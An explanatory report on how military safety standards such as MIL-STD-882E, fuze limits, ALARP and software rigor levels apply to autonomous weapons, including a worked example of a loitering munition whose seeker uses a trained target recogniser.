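# Safety assessment of autonomous weapons against the risk thresholds for conventional weapons

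## What does it mean to call a weapon safe?

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons existed before modern artificial intelligence; since 1980, warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically. Armed forces now want to use them against more kinds of targets and in more kinds of places, and the weapons' software increasingly learns to recognise targets from example images. Before a military fields any weapon, its safety engineers and review boards examine it, and they hold some weapons to limits on accidental harm as strict as one failure in a million. No single limit applies to all conventional weapons, and most existing limits cover accidents, such as a shell exploding in the gun, but not attacks on the wrong target.

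*Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026) compares military safety standards with civilian ones and finds that safety in the military standards concerns harm that the designers and operators did not intend. A weapon can therefore be reviewed for safety even though it exists to do harm.

Braun and colleagues use a ground-based air-defence missile as their worked example. Military decisions and the laws of war govern the missile's mission, which is to destroy attacking aircraft. Safety engineers deal with unintended harm, such as when the missile ignites by itself on the launcher, or misses and comes down on a house. Unintended harm does not require a malfunction, since debris can fall on a town even when the interception goes as planned. Braun and colleagues also include the harm that the attacker would do if nobody fired, because without that threat there would be little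 reason to accept the other risks.

### Hazard, mishap and risk

An artillery shell is simple enough to illustrate the engineers' vocabulary. It is a steel case full of explosive with a fuze in the nose. The fuze has to set off the explosive when the shell reaches the target and at no other time.

MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard practice for system safety, defines a hazard as "a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned ..." that kills, injures or does damage. The *System Safety* entry in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, quotes the full definition. The unplanned event is called a mishap. For example, a fuze that can arm too early is a hazard, and if it causes an explosion in the barrel, that explosion is a mishap. A hazard can also exist for decades without causing a mishap, as when a faulty fuze stays in a depot.

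Severity is how bad the mishap would be. A burst barrel that kills the crew ranks near the top of any scale, and a damp crate that ruins a few shells ranks near the bottom. Probability is how often the mishap would happen, and it means little without a unit, such as per round fired, per year in storage, or over the life of the gun. If one shell in a million bursts early, a single crew will probably never see it happen, but an army that fires two million shells a year should expect two such accidents annually.

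Engineers following MIL-STD-882E rate each hazard by severity and probability, which together make up its risk. According to AcqNotes' *System Safety*, a guide to US defence purchasing, they then try to eliminate the hazard, and where they cannot, they reduce its risk to the lowest acceptable level that cost, schedule and performance allow.

Whether a risk is acceptable depends on risk tolerance, the amount of risk that an organisation or a society will bear for what it gets in return. This tolerance changes with circumstances. Braun and colleagues suspect that people would barely tolerate an accidental missile launch in peacetime, but that their tolerance might change dramatically once they felt under threat. An army short of ammunition may likewise issue shell fuzes that it would have scrapped a year earlier, even though the fuzes are no safer than they were.

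A risk threshold sets how much risk is tolerable. If a weapon's risk is above the threshold, somebody has to reduce it, for example by redesigning the fuze or changing how crews handle the weapon. Once the risk is below the threshold, an official with the right authority may accept what remains.

Braun and colleagues point out that military standards define safety absolutely, as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage, but then set out procedures for tolerating some risk. No live shell could meet that definition, so in practice a "safe" shell is one whose remaining risk is low enough for the responsible official to accept. Civilian standards allow for some risk in the definition itself. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains that the main standard for road vehicles defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk.

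### Which weapons are autonomous

The most commonly cited definition of an autonomous weapon, from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), is a weapon that can select and engage targets without further operator input. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, meets this definition. Once the crew has switched it to automatic mode, its radar finds incoming missiles, its computer picks out the threatening ones, and the gun fires. A sailor can stop it, but the directive still classes it as an autonomous weapon, of the "operator-supervised" kind, because nobody has to approve each shot.

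People often confuse three other kinds of system with autonomous weapons:

- **A remotely piloted drone.** The MQ-9 Reaper can follow a route by itself, but a crew on the ground chooses the target and releases the weapon. Autonomy in navigation alone does not put a system in the autonomous class.
- **A homing weapon.** A soldier with a Javelin anti-tank missile locks it onto one particular tank before launch, and the missile then steers itself. The directive classes such weapons as semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target.
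- **Software that recommends targets.** The Maven Smart System, which the US military uses, combines images and other sensor data and marks possible targets on a screen. Staff decide what to do about them, and a separate weapon carries out any strike.

The difference between a homing weapon and an autonomous one can be small. Under the directive, a weapon is still semi-autonomous if its operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A model of tank is too general to count as such a group. A missile sent to search a valley for any tank of a given model would be autonomous, even if it carried the same seeker and warhead as one aimed at a formation the operator had already found.

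Governments still dispute the definition of an autonomous weapon. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) observe in *Meaningful Human Command* that no definition is universally accepted and that most of the literature treats autonomy as a spectrum. Careful definitions can differ so much that they disagree on whether mines count. The Pentagon exempts mines from its directive, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), counts them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because a mine goes off in response to whatever triggers its sensor.

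A United Nations group of government experts agreed on a working characterisation of autonomous weapons in September 2026. Its chair recorded in a United Nations session that the wording depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. Delegations had argued that week over whether to restrict the text to lethal force and whether to exclude fire-and-forget weapons. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) debate, Ireland objected that an operator's judgement about a chosen target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates. This matters in practice because a Javelin missile flies for seconds, while some munitions circle for an hour or more. In November a review conference extended the talks through 2028 without starting negotiations on binding rules, the Turkish broadcaster Anews reported.

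### Safe, effective and lawful

A weapon is safe if it causes little unintended harm. It is effective if it hits and destroys what its users aim it at. Whether it is lawful depends partly on the weapon, since treaties ban some kinds outright, and partly on how people use it. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians (distinction), refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage (proportionality), and take feasible steps to spare civilians (precautions).

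A weapon can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the late 1980s the US Army produced the M687, an artillery shell that kept two chemicals apart until firing, when they mixed to form the nerve agent sarin. The design was meant to let soldiers store and move the shell more safely, since it contained no sarin until it was fired, but the Chemical Weapons Convention still bans it. An ordinary high-explosive shell with a faulty fuze may be lawful to fire and devastating where it lands, yet still kill the crew that loads it.

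Safety can also conflict with effectiveness, because a weapon that never fires will never hit the wrong person but cannot carry out its mission. In the glossary of its directive, the U.S. Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission, not as refusing to engage at all. The directive also lists the legal review separately from the checks on failures and on effectiveness.

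An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to target. The Pentagon's definition also includes collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The operators' intent is harder to determine with an autonomous weapon, because they choose a type of target and an area, and may not know which object the weapon will strike or when.

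The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. Suppose a commander activates an autonomous weapon to find and strike that type of bus while the soldiers are using it, and the weapon finds and strikes one after they have left. The software has identified the bus correctly and the warhead has worked, so the weapon has succeeded by an engineer's measure of accuracy, but it has struck a civilian object. Under the Pentagon's definition, this is very probably also an unintended engagement, since the commander wanted to hit soldiers.

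The ICRC would address this by restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, whose status is much less likely to change before the strike. It also holds commanders responsible for judging in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. On that view, the strike on the bus would be unlawful if the commander could reasonably have foreseen the change.

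The example also exposes a gap in the older way of reviewing weapons. If an artillery observer sends the wrong coordinates and a shell hits a farmhouse, the shell has worked as designed. Investigators will look at the observer and the chain of command, not the fuze. An autonomous weapon selects the target itself, so a similar mistake would be an error by the weapon.

The definition of a mishap covers a strike on the wrong people, because such a strike is an unplanned event that kills. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, MIL-STD-882E brings the hazards of autonomous weapons into the system safety process. Numerical limits are scarcer. The Pentagon's directive sets no "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy and leaves its research officials to establish them.

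### How a target recogniser learns

An engineer can write down how an artillery fuze should behave. Typically, the fuze must stay locked until the shock of firing and then the rapid spin of the shell have released it. A second engineer can check the drawings, parts and test results against that rule.

A modern target recogniser has no such rule. Its developers first collect thousands of images, and people label each one as a tank, a lorry or nothing of interest. A computer stores each image as a grid of numbers, with one or more for each pixel. The recogniser, usually a neural network, uses a long chain of simple arithmetic to turn those numbers into a score for each label. The arithmetic contains millions of adjustable values, called weights, which start out more or less random, so the first scores are useless.

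During training, the developers' program feeds an image to the model, compares the model's scores with the human label, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The developers then test the model on labelled images that they kept out of training, and choose the minimum score at which the system treats something as a target. A higher minimum produces fewer false alarms but more missed tanks.

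The developers wrote the training procedure and chose the example photographs, and the procedure produced the model's weights. The weights contain no statement of what a tank looks like. If most of the tanks in the photographs stood on muddy tracks, the model may respond partly to mud, and nobody would learn this by reading the weights. A specification can require the model to find 95 out of 100 tanks in a given set of images, but it cannot list what the model will do with a tractor under a camouflage net, or with the many other things on a battlefield that nobody photographed.

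Car industry standards class the resulting failures as "functional insufficiencies", where the requirements were incomplete or the technology was not good enough, and distinguish them from malfunctions, where something breaks or departs from the design. In one incident that Koopman and Widen collected, a robotaxi tracked the front half of an articulated bus, ignored the back half and drove into it. This could happen without any part breaking, even though no requirement called for it.

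Some systems could also keep learning after activation, so the weapon in use would differ from the one engineers tested. The ICRC singles these out as potentially indiscriminate by nature, because their users could not predict or explain what they would do. Freezing the weights before fielding stops the model from changing after it is tested, but the model is still opaque.

### The evidence for safety

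Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. For the shell, engineers spin fuzes on a test rig and confirm that they arm when they should; for the recogniser, they confirm that it reaches the required score on the agreed images. Validation means checking that the system does its job safely in the conditions where people will use it. For the shell, those include worn guns and tired crews; for the recogniser, they include smoke, bad light and an enemy who paints his lorries to confuse the camera. A recogniser can pass verification easily and still fail validation because the agreed images did not resemble those conditions.

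Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably. A safety case is a common way to set out that evidence, as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Koopman and Widen trace the usual definition to a British defence standard and see a difficulty with the "stated environment". With older machines, engineers could rely on a human to stay inside it, as a pilot does by avoiding extreme weather. An autonomous system has to detect for itself that it has left the conditions its safety case covers, and then respond in an acceptably safe way. The U.S. Department of Defense similarly requires a weapon to break off an engagement or get new instructions from an operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the time, area and other limits its commanders intended.

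## What risk thresholds do conventional weapons have to meet?

The Pentagon rates accident risk in all its weapons by one general method, set out in MIL-STD-882E. Engineers use it to rank hazards, and the ranking determines who may accept the risk. The method has no cut-off that a design must meet, but some weapons also have to meet numerical limits on a single part, such as the fuze, or a single activity, such as test firing. A design that exceeds one of these limits needs more work or a formal waiver.

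### The risk matrix

The current version of MIL-STD-882E, the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is a 2012 text with amendments. Engineers first rate how severe a mishap could be. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, do significant and irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. It is Critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. It is Marginal if it could make someone miss at least a day's work or cost at least $100,000, and anything less severe is Negligible. Because one possible death is enough for the top category, a burst barrel that could kill a single gunner gets the same rating as an explosion that could sink a ship.

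Engineers then estimate how likely the mishap is, on a scale from A (Frequent) to E (Improbable), with F for eliminated hazards. An appendix gives example figures for each level. The table below shows these figures and the risk level for each pairing of severity and likelihood.

| Probability level | Example figure | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
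| B Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable | under 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F Eliminated | cannot happen | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

"Low" appears only in the last column of the matrix, so a mishap that could kill is rated Medium at best, and only when its probability is below one in a million. Designers can improve on that only by eliminating the hazard, and the standard does not let them claim to have done so based on training, warnings or protective equipment. The Improbable row has no lower limit, so a fatal accident that happens once in two million firings gets the same rating as one that happens once in two billion.

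The one-in-a-million figure came more from a committee's choice than from calculation. McAllister and Turner, in *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, a briefing written while the current edition was in draft, recall that the committee had too few levels to go down by a factor of ten each time. It therefore jumped from one in a thousand to one in a million, a number that came from the munitions field and seemed "unapproachable". Because of the jump, the Remote level covers a thousandfold range, so a fatal accident once in 2,000 firings and one once in 900,000 both rate as Serious. The standard's first edition, in 1969, had no matrix, and example figures first appeared in the 1993 edition.

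The appendix is guidance, and programmes may use other figures if they document them. They also choose the unit, which can be the life of one item, a missile firing, a flight hour, a mile driven or a year of service. The US Air Force's *Airworthiness Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2020) uses the same letters for aircraft but gives probabilities per flight hour or sortie. Its Frequent level starts at one in a thousand instead of one in ten. For weapons released from an aircraft, it gives probabilities per release.

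A fault's risk rating can depend on whether its probability is measured per flight hour or per aircraft lifetime. Suppose a fatal fault occurs slightly less than once in a million flight hours. On the Air Force's scale that is Improbable, so the risk is Medium. But an aircraft that flies 8,000 hours over its life has nearly a 1 in 125 chance of having the fault. An engineer who counted per aircraft lifetime and used the appendix's figures would rate the same fault Occasional and the risk High.

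### Who accepts the risk

Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the acquisition executive of either the service buying the weapon or the department itself decides whether to accept High risks. A program executive officer, who typically oversees a group of related programmes, decides on Serious risks, and the manager of the individual programme decides on Medium and Low risks. A representative of the weapon's future users must also agree to accept any Serious or High risk.

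These officials have to accept a risk before the programme exposes anyone to it. Rodriguez (2012) explains in *MIL-STD-882E* that until 2007 the Pentagon required acceptance only once, after engineers had finished their mitigation. Programmes then treated the hazard as closed and stopped looking for ways to reduce it.

MIL-STD-882 defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate official "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". No risk level in its matrix rules out a weapon, so a munition with a High risk can enter service if the appropriate official accepts that risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes the standard as defining thresholds for acceptable risk, which is true only in the limited sense that the thresholds determine how senior the deciding official must be.

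### A worked example

For example, an artillery shell might explode in the barrel. The failure rates here are invented and counted per shell fired. In the first design, a single lock keeps the fuze from arming until the shell is clear of the gun. The lock fails once in 500 shells, and for simplicity we assume that every failure sets off the shell. The explosion could kill the crew, so its severity is Catastrophic. A probability of one in 500 is Occasional. Together, these ratings make the risk High.

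The designers add a second lock that works on a different principle and also fails once in 500 shells. The shell now explodes early only when both locks fail, which happens once in 250,000 shells if the failures are independent. That rate makes the hazard Remote and lowers the risk to Serious. Better springs then cut each lock's failure rate to one in 2,000, so both fail in one shell out of four million. The hazard is now Improbable and the risk is Medium, which the programme manager may accept.

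The severity has stayed the same. To lower it, the army would have to limit the harm the explosion does, for instance by having the crew load and fire the gun remotely from behind armour. The standard also ranks remedies in order of preference: removing the hazard, changing the design to reduce the risk, adding engineered features such as the locks, adding warning devices, and finally using signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Where a mishap could kill, the standard advises against relying on that last group alone.

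The multiplication works only if nothing can disable both locks at once. If rough handling breaks both in one shell out of 100,000, early explosions will be at least that common and the risk will still be Serious. *MIL-STD-1316E*, an edition of the Pentagon's design standard for fuzes, therefore requires that fuzes not be susceptible to common causes of failure and prohibits any single point of failure before or at the start of the arming cycle.

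The improved shell's risk may still be higher than Medium. An army that fires two million of them a year should expect an early explosion about every two years, or five in a decade. MIL-STD-882E has a second set of descriptions for whole fleets, in which Improbable means "unlikely to occur, but possible" and Occasional means "will occur several times". If five explosions in a decade count as Occasional, the risk would be High again. McAllister and Turner note that the previous edition applied its figures to the individual item, while the edition before that did not specify. Under the current appendix, the programme chooses between item and fleet, and is asked to define the size of the fleet.

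### Limits on fuzes, test ranges and duds

The best-known fixed limit applies to fuzes. Under MIL-STD-1316E, the safety system may fail in no more than one fuze in a million between manufacture and the intentional start of the arming sequence, a period that includes years of storage, transport and handling. For munitions launched from a tube, the standard allows up to one fuze in ten thousand to arm before it leaves the tube. An armed fuze still needs something to set it off, so the risk of an explosion in the tube is lower than the risk of early arming.

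The current edition, the US military's *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017), keeps the one-in-a-million limit. NATO's fuze safety agreement, STANAG 4187, has the same limit. Its detailed requirements are now in NATO's *AOP-4187*, which covers both operational and training munitions. Manufacturers cannot show such a low rate by test-firing alone, so they rely heavily on analysis of the fuze's separate locks.

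Test ranges set limits on casualties rather than faults. Under the 2020 edition of RCC 321, a standard shared by American ranges, no mission may expose any member of the public to more than a one-in-a-million chance of death or serious injury. Expected casualties among the public as a whole may not exceed one per 10,000 missions. The limits are looser for people whose work is essential to the test.

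Range officers can often meet these limits without making the weapon more reliable, by clearing shipping from the area, moving the launch point, or fitting a device that destroys a stray missile in flight. Suppose one test missile in 50 goes astray, and over open sea a stray has a one-in-1,000 chance of hurting someone. The range should expect one casualty in 50,000 missions, well within the collective limit. If it fired the same missile near a town, where one stray in ten hurt someone, the expected casualties per mission would be 20 times the limit.

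A dud is a munition that fails to explode when it should. Fuze designers have to trade duds against early explosions, because each lock that prevents an early explosion can cause a dud if it doesn't release on time. Duds matter most with cluster weapons, which scatter dozens or hundreds of small submunitions, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later.

In 2001 the Pentagon set a goal that 99 percent of new submunitions work. In 2008 it announced that after 2018 it would no longer use cluster weapons that left more than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded. In 2017 it still had too few replacements, so it dropped the deadline and let senior commanders approve the use of older stock. Under the 2017 policy, new purchases had to meet the 1 percent limit or have other safeguards, such as submunitions that deactivate themselves.

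American law also allowed exports of cluster munitions only if their dud rate was 1 percent or less. President Biden waived that restriction in 2023 to send Ukraine artillery shells with dud rates that the Pentagon put at no more than 2.35 percent. At that rate, a shell with 72 submunitions leaves about 1.7 duds on average. Although the limit was clear and numerical, the government set it aside twice when it decided that it needed the weapons.

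### Risk as low as reasonably practicable

Britain's main defence safety standard, Def Stan 00-056, requires contractors to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) rather than meet a fixed figure. Braun and colleagues describe ALARP as central to the standard, which they trace partly to the government's duty to look after people in military service.

In British law, a risk meets the ALARP test when the money, time and trouble of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. If a £200 guard on an ammunition hoist would probably save a loader's hand, the contractor has to fit it, however rare such injuries already are. The contractor would not have to spend £300 million on a new hoist to prevent the same injury. A weapon can therefore be well within every numerical limit and still fail the test because its makers left out a cheap improvement. The American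 duty to reduce risk is weaker because cost and schedule can limit it.

ALARP usually operates below an upper limit. Guidance from Britain's civil safety regulator puts this limit at a yearly risk of death of about one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public on whom an industry imposes risk. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis whom Khlaaf and Myers West quote, recommended the same one-in-10,000 limit for nuclear power.

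### Safety Integrity Levels

Safety Integrity Levels (SILs) come from IEC 61508, an international civil industry standard for electronic safety systems in places such as chemical plants. Each level sets how reliably a protective function has to work. For a function that acts only when something goes wrong, such as relieving pressure in a tank, SIL 1 allows fewer than one failure in ten demands. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 allows fewer than one in 10,000. Functions that run continuously have hourly limits instead, and SIL 4 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

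Engineers derive the required safety integrity level (SIL) from a risk already judged tolerable. If pressure in a tank rises dangerously once a year, and the owner will tolerate less than one rupture in 1,000 years, the safety valve must fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000, which is SIL 3. Meeting that level does not show that the tolerated risk is reasonable. MIL-STD-882E does not use SILs. For software, it sets a level of rigor, which determines how much checking a function receives but does not specify a failure rate.

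The limits use different units, as the next table shows.

| Limit | Figure | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Fuze safety failure before arming starts (MIL-STD-1316, STANAG 4187) | 1 in 1,000,000 | fuze |
| Fuze arming before it leaves the tube (MIL-STD-1316E) | 1 in 10,000 | fuze |
| Casualty risk to one member of the public (RCC 321) | 1 in 1,000,000 | person, per mission |
| Expected casualties among the whole public (RCC 321) | 1 in 10,000 | mission |
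| Duds in newly bought US cluster weapons (2017 policy) | 1 in 100, or other safeguards | submunition |
| ALARP (Def Stan 00-056) | none; civil guidance puts the ceiling for the public at 1 death in 10,000 | person, per year |
| SIL 4, continuous operation (IEC 61508, civil) | under 1 dangerous failure in 100,000,000 | hour |

### Is a strike on the wrong target a mishap?

The weapons limits in the table cover munitions that explode early, fail to explode or fly off course, but none of them covers a weapon that aims at the wrong target and hits it.

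The definition of a mishap in MIL-STD-882E covers unintentional deaths, even if nothing malfunctions. It therefore includes a strike in which an autonomous weapon mistakes an ambulance for an armoured vehicle and kills the patients, because nobody intended to kill them.

A programme's lawyers could argue that a strike on an ambulance was not a mishap, because the weapon was sent to fire and did. They could cite the word "unplanned" in the definition of a hazard, which according to Rodriguez the drafters added to emphasise that mishaps are typically not planned. But a commander who sends a weapon to destroy enemy vehicles has not planned for it to destroy an ambulance. The lawyers' argument is stronger for deaths that the commander foresaw and accepted, such as those of people living beside an ammunition depot.

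Experts classify foreseen collateral deaths differently. Braun and colleagues count collateral damage, like an accidental launch, as unintended harm that designers should reduce. The Pentagon counts collateral damage as an unintended engagement only when it exceeds the permitted amount.

The 2023 amendments to MIL-STD-882E added civilian harm to the standard but left this question open. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, explains that the amendments followed from a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm, which called for safety reviews to consider features such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch or adjust the size of its explosion. The amended standard defines civilian harm as casualties and damage to civilian objects that result from military operations, which includes harm from strikes that go as planned. It also adds civilian-harm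 requirements to the examples of requirements that a programme must identify and include in its specifications.

Hales lists no change to the definition of a mishap or to the matrix, so a programme might be required to specify an abort function but not to estimate how often its weapon would strike civilians by mistake. In *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, Pentagon engineering officials DeLuca and Vega (2024) presented the amended standard alongside the directive on autonomous weapons. They highlighted the directive's aim of reducing unintended engagements but gave no acceptable rate for them.

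If a programme does treat wrong-target strikes as mishaps, their severity is Catastrophic because they could kill people. With the appendix's probability figures, the matrix would rate one wrong target in 200 engagements as a High risk and one in 5,000 as a Serious risk. The risk would fall to Medium only below one in a million. Even at one in 200, the standard would let the weapon enter service if the acquisition executive accepted the risk and the users' representative agreed.

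### Ordinary misses and expected civilian deaths

Military planners expect some bombs and shells to miss and allow for it. They measure accuracy by circular error probable, the radius around the aim point within which half the rounds should land. This radius is about five metres for the JDAM, a bomb with a satellite guidance kit. Half of the bombs may land farther away, and landing outside the radius is not in itself treated as an accident.

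American forces call an air attack "danger close" if the weapon has at least a one-in-1,000 chance of incapacitating the nearest friendly soldiers. The ground commander can still order the attack but has to accept the risk explicitly.

Planners assess the risk to civilians using collateral damage estimation. They start with a known target and a chosen weapon, work out how far the weapon's blast and fragments could do serious harm, and check whether homes, hospitals or other civilian buildings lie within that distance. If any do, they look for a smaller bomb, a delayed fuze or a different angle of attack. If buildings are still at risk, they estimate how many civilians would be killed or injured, based on the type of building, the usual number of people in it and the time of day. If the estimate exceeds a threshold in the operation's rules, someone more senior decides whether to attack.

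In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, strikes likely to kill more than 30 civilians needed the approval of Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary. The American air commander later said that his side had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved them all. Like the risk levels in MIL-STD-882E, the threshold determined whose approval was needed but did not prohibit anything.

The estimate applies to a single strike that goes as planned. The American method leaves out weapon malfunctions, delivery errors and civilians passing by, and it assumes planners have identified the target correctly. It sets no limit on how often strikes may go wrong.

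When American forces hit the wrong target, the military investigates the people and procedures involved. In October 2015, the crew of an AC-130 gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building that the Taliban had seized, and killed 42 people. The gunship's weapons had worked, and military investigators attributed the attack to human error, compounded by failures of procedure and equipment. The military disciplined 16 people. It had no permitted rate of mistaken strikes to compare the attack with.

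Collateral damage estimation is also hard to apply to an autonomous weapon, because planners cannot measure the distance from a target to the nearest house until the weapon has found the target. They could assume that the target will be in the most crowded spot in the search area, but that might rule out most missions near a town. Alternatively, they could confine the weapon to places with no civilians.

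## How do safety engineers assess software that chooses targets?

To place a hazard in the risk matrix, engineers need to know how often it will lead to a mishap. For a fuze lock, they can use the record of thousands of similar springs and pins that have failed in tests or in service. Software has no such record. It does not wear out, and every copy is the same, so a bug in one munition is in all of them. The bug typically causes a failure only under particular conditions, so the failure rate depends on how often those conditions occur, which engineers may not know before the weapon is used in combat.

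For this reason MIL-STD-882E does not rely on a failure probability for software. It describes that probability as "difficult at best" to determine for a single software function, and it rules out basing it on historical data. Engineers instead rate how severe the mishap could be and how much control the software has over the hardware that could cause it. These two ratings determine how closely they check the software, since closer checking should leave fewer dangerous faults.

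### Control categories and level of rigor

Engineers assign each software function to one of five software control categories. The category and the severity of the mishap together determine the function's software criticality index, which runs from 1 (most critical) to 5. The last four columns of the table show the index for each severity.

| Software control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
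|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware when nothing can step in to prevent a mishap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to step in, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant, independent safeguards against each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
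| 4 Influential | Gives operators safety-related information, but they need not act on it to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the function's level of rigor. At index 1, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. At index 2 it may leave out the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. At index 4 it needs to carry out only safety tests, and at index 5 it needs no analysis or tests.

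For example, a rule might forbid a munition to arm within 500 metres of its launcher. Engineers analysing the requirements would ask whether 500 metres is far enough, and what the munition should do if it can no longer determine its position. Those analysing the architecture and design might find that the arming program shares a processor with the camera and could stall when the camera is busy. Code analysts would read the lines that compare the distance with 500, and might find that one programmer had used feet instead of metres. Testers would feed the munition false positions to try to make it arm too soon.

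*Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) divides the software safety process into 13 tasks. It is a guide from the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, the panel that reviews software in joint weapons. Early on, engineers list all the system's functions and work out what would happen if each one failed. Later they trace each safety requirement through the design to the finished software, and check that the tests cover it. The buyer and the developer can agree to tailor the tasks, but the buyer must write them into the contract, or the programme will probably fall short of what the services require.

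A programme that skips some of the index 1 work can still field its weapon, but it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a case for accepting the High risk. That case goes to the acquisition executive. Unfinished work counts as a Serious risk at index 2, Medium at index 3 and Low at index 4.

Completing the required checks does not produce a failure rate either. The standard specifies that the table of indices is "not an assessment of risk", although it resembles the risk matrix. Engineers take any faults they find into account when they judge the whole hazard, and an appendix gives an example of how to do this. A weapon's software can therefore go through all the checks without anyone estimating how often it will pick the wrong target.

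### The seeker on a loitering munition

A loitering munition circles over an area, looks for a target, then dives on it and explodes. Suppose an army wants one whose seeker uses a trained recogniser to find armoured vehicles in camera images. The engineers start by identifying what could go wrong, such as the recogniser labelling a civilian bus as an armoured vehicle. The munition could then kill the passengers, so they rate the severity as Catastrophic.

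This assumes that a strike on the wrong target is a mishap, which a programme's lawyers might dispute. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) supports the engineers' assumption by listing firing on unintended targets as one of its five examples of mishaps, but it gives no acceptable rate for them.

In the first design, the seeker draws a box around a vehicle on an operator's screen, and the munition dives only if the operator confirms the target. A strict engineer would put the recogniser in category 2, which makes its index 1. The design meets one condition of category 3, because a person has to complete the command, but category 3 also requires redundant, independent safeguards against each hazard. The operator is a single safeguard, and not a very independent one, because they see only the seeker's picture with the seeker's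 label on it.

The designers could reach category 3 by adding safeguards that do not depend on the recogniser. For instance, a small radar could check that the object is the right size and shape, and a separate computer could reject any target outside an agreed boundary. If these safeguards and the operator together cover the hazard, the index changes to 2 and the programme no longer has to analyse the code.

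Now suppose the army removes the operator, perhaps because the enemy keeps jamming the radio link. If nothing else can stop the dive, the recogniser is in category 1 and its index is 1. If the munition keeps its radar and boundary checks, the designers might argue for category 2, but the index would still be 1.

| Version of the munition | Category | Index | Required work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator confirms; radar and boundary checks | 3 | 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety tests |
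| Operator confirms; no other safeguard | 2 | 1 | The same, plus code analysis |
| No confirmation, but an operator has time to abort | 2 | 1 | The same, plus code analysis |
| No operator and no other safeguard | 1 | 1 | The same, plus code analysis |

Removing the operator from the best-protected version adds only code analysis to the required work. The last two rows also require the same work as each other, so where a mishap could kill, the standard requires no more checking of a munition that nobody can call off than of one that an operator can.

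The operator's confirmation also does not cover tracking during the dive, when software has to stay on the chosen vehicle. If that vehicle passes close to a bus, the tracker might switch to the bus, and nobody could react if this happened in the last two seconds. Tracking could therefore be a category 1 function even in a munition whose target recognition is in category 3.

### Where learned software breaks the method

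Much of the munition's software is ordinary code for navigation, arming and communication, which engineers can analyse in the usual way. The usual analysis works worst on the recogniser, which is the part most likely to choose the wrong target.

Engineers can write a requirement that the seeker must never select an ambulance. In ordinary software, they would then find and check the part of the design that meets it. A trained network has no such part, because its response to ambulances is spread across weights that also affect its response to other objects. The requirements will also be incomplete, since nobody can list everything the seeker will encounter.

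Reading a neural network's code reveals little about how it chooses targets. Two teams could use identical code to train one network on tanks and another on cats, and a code review would not reveal the difference, which is in the weights. The weights count as software under MIL-STD-882E, whose definition includes "computer data", but analysts cannot review them line by line as they would code.

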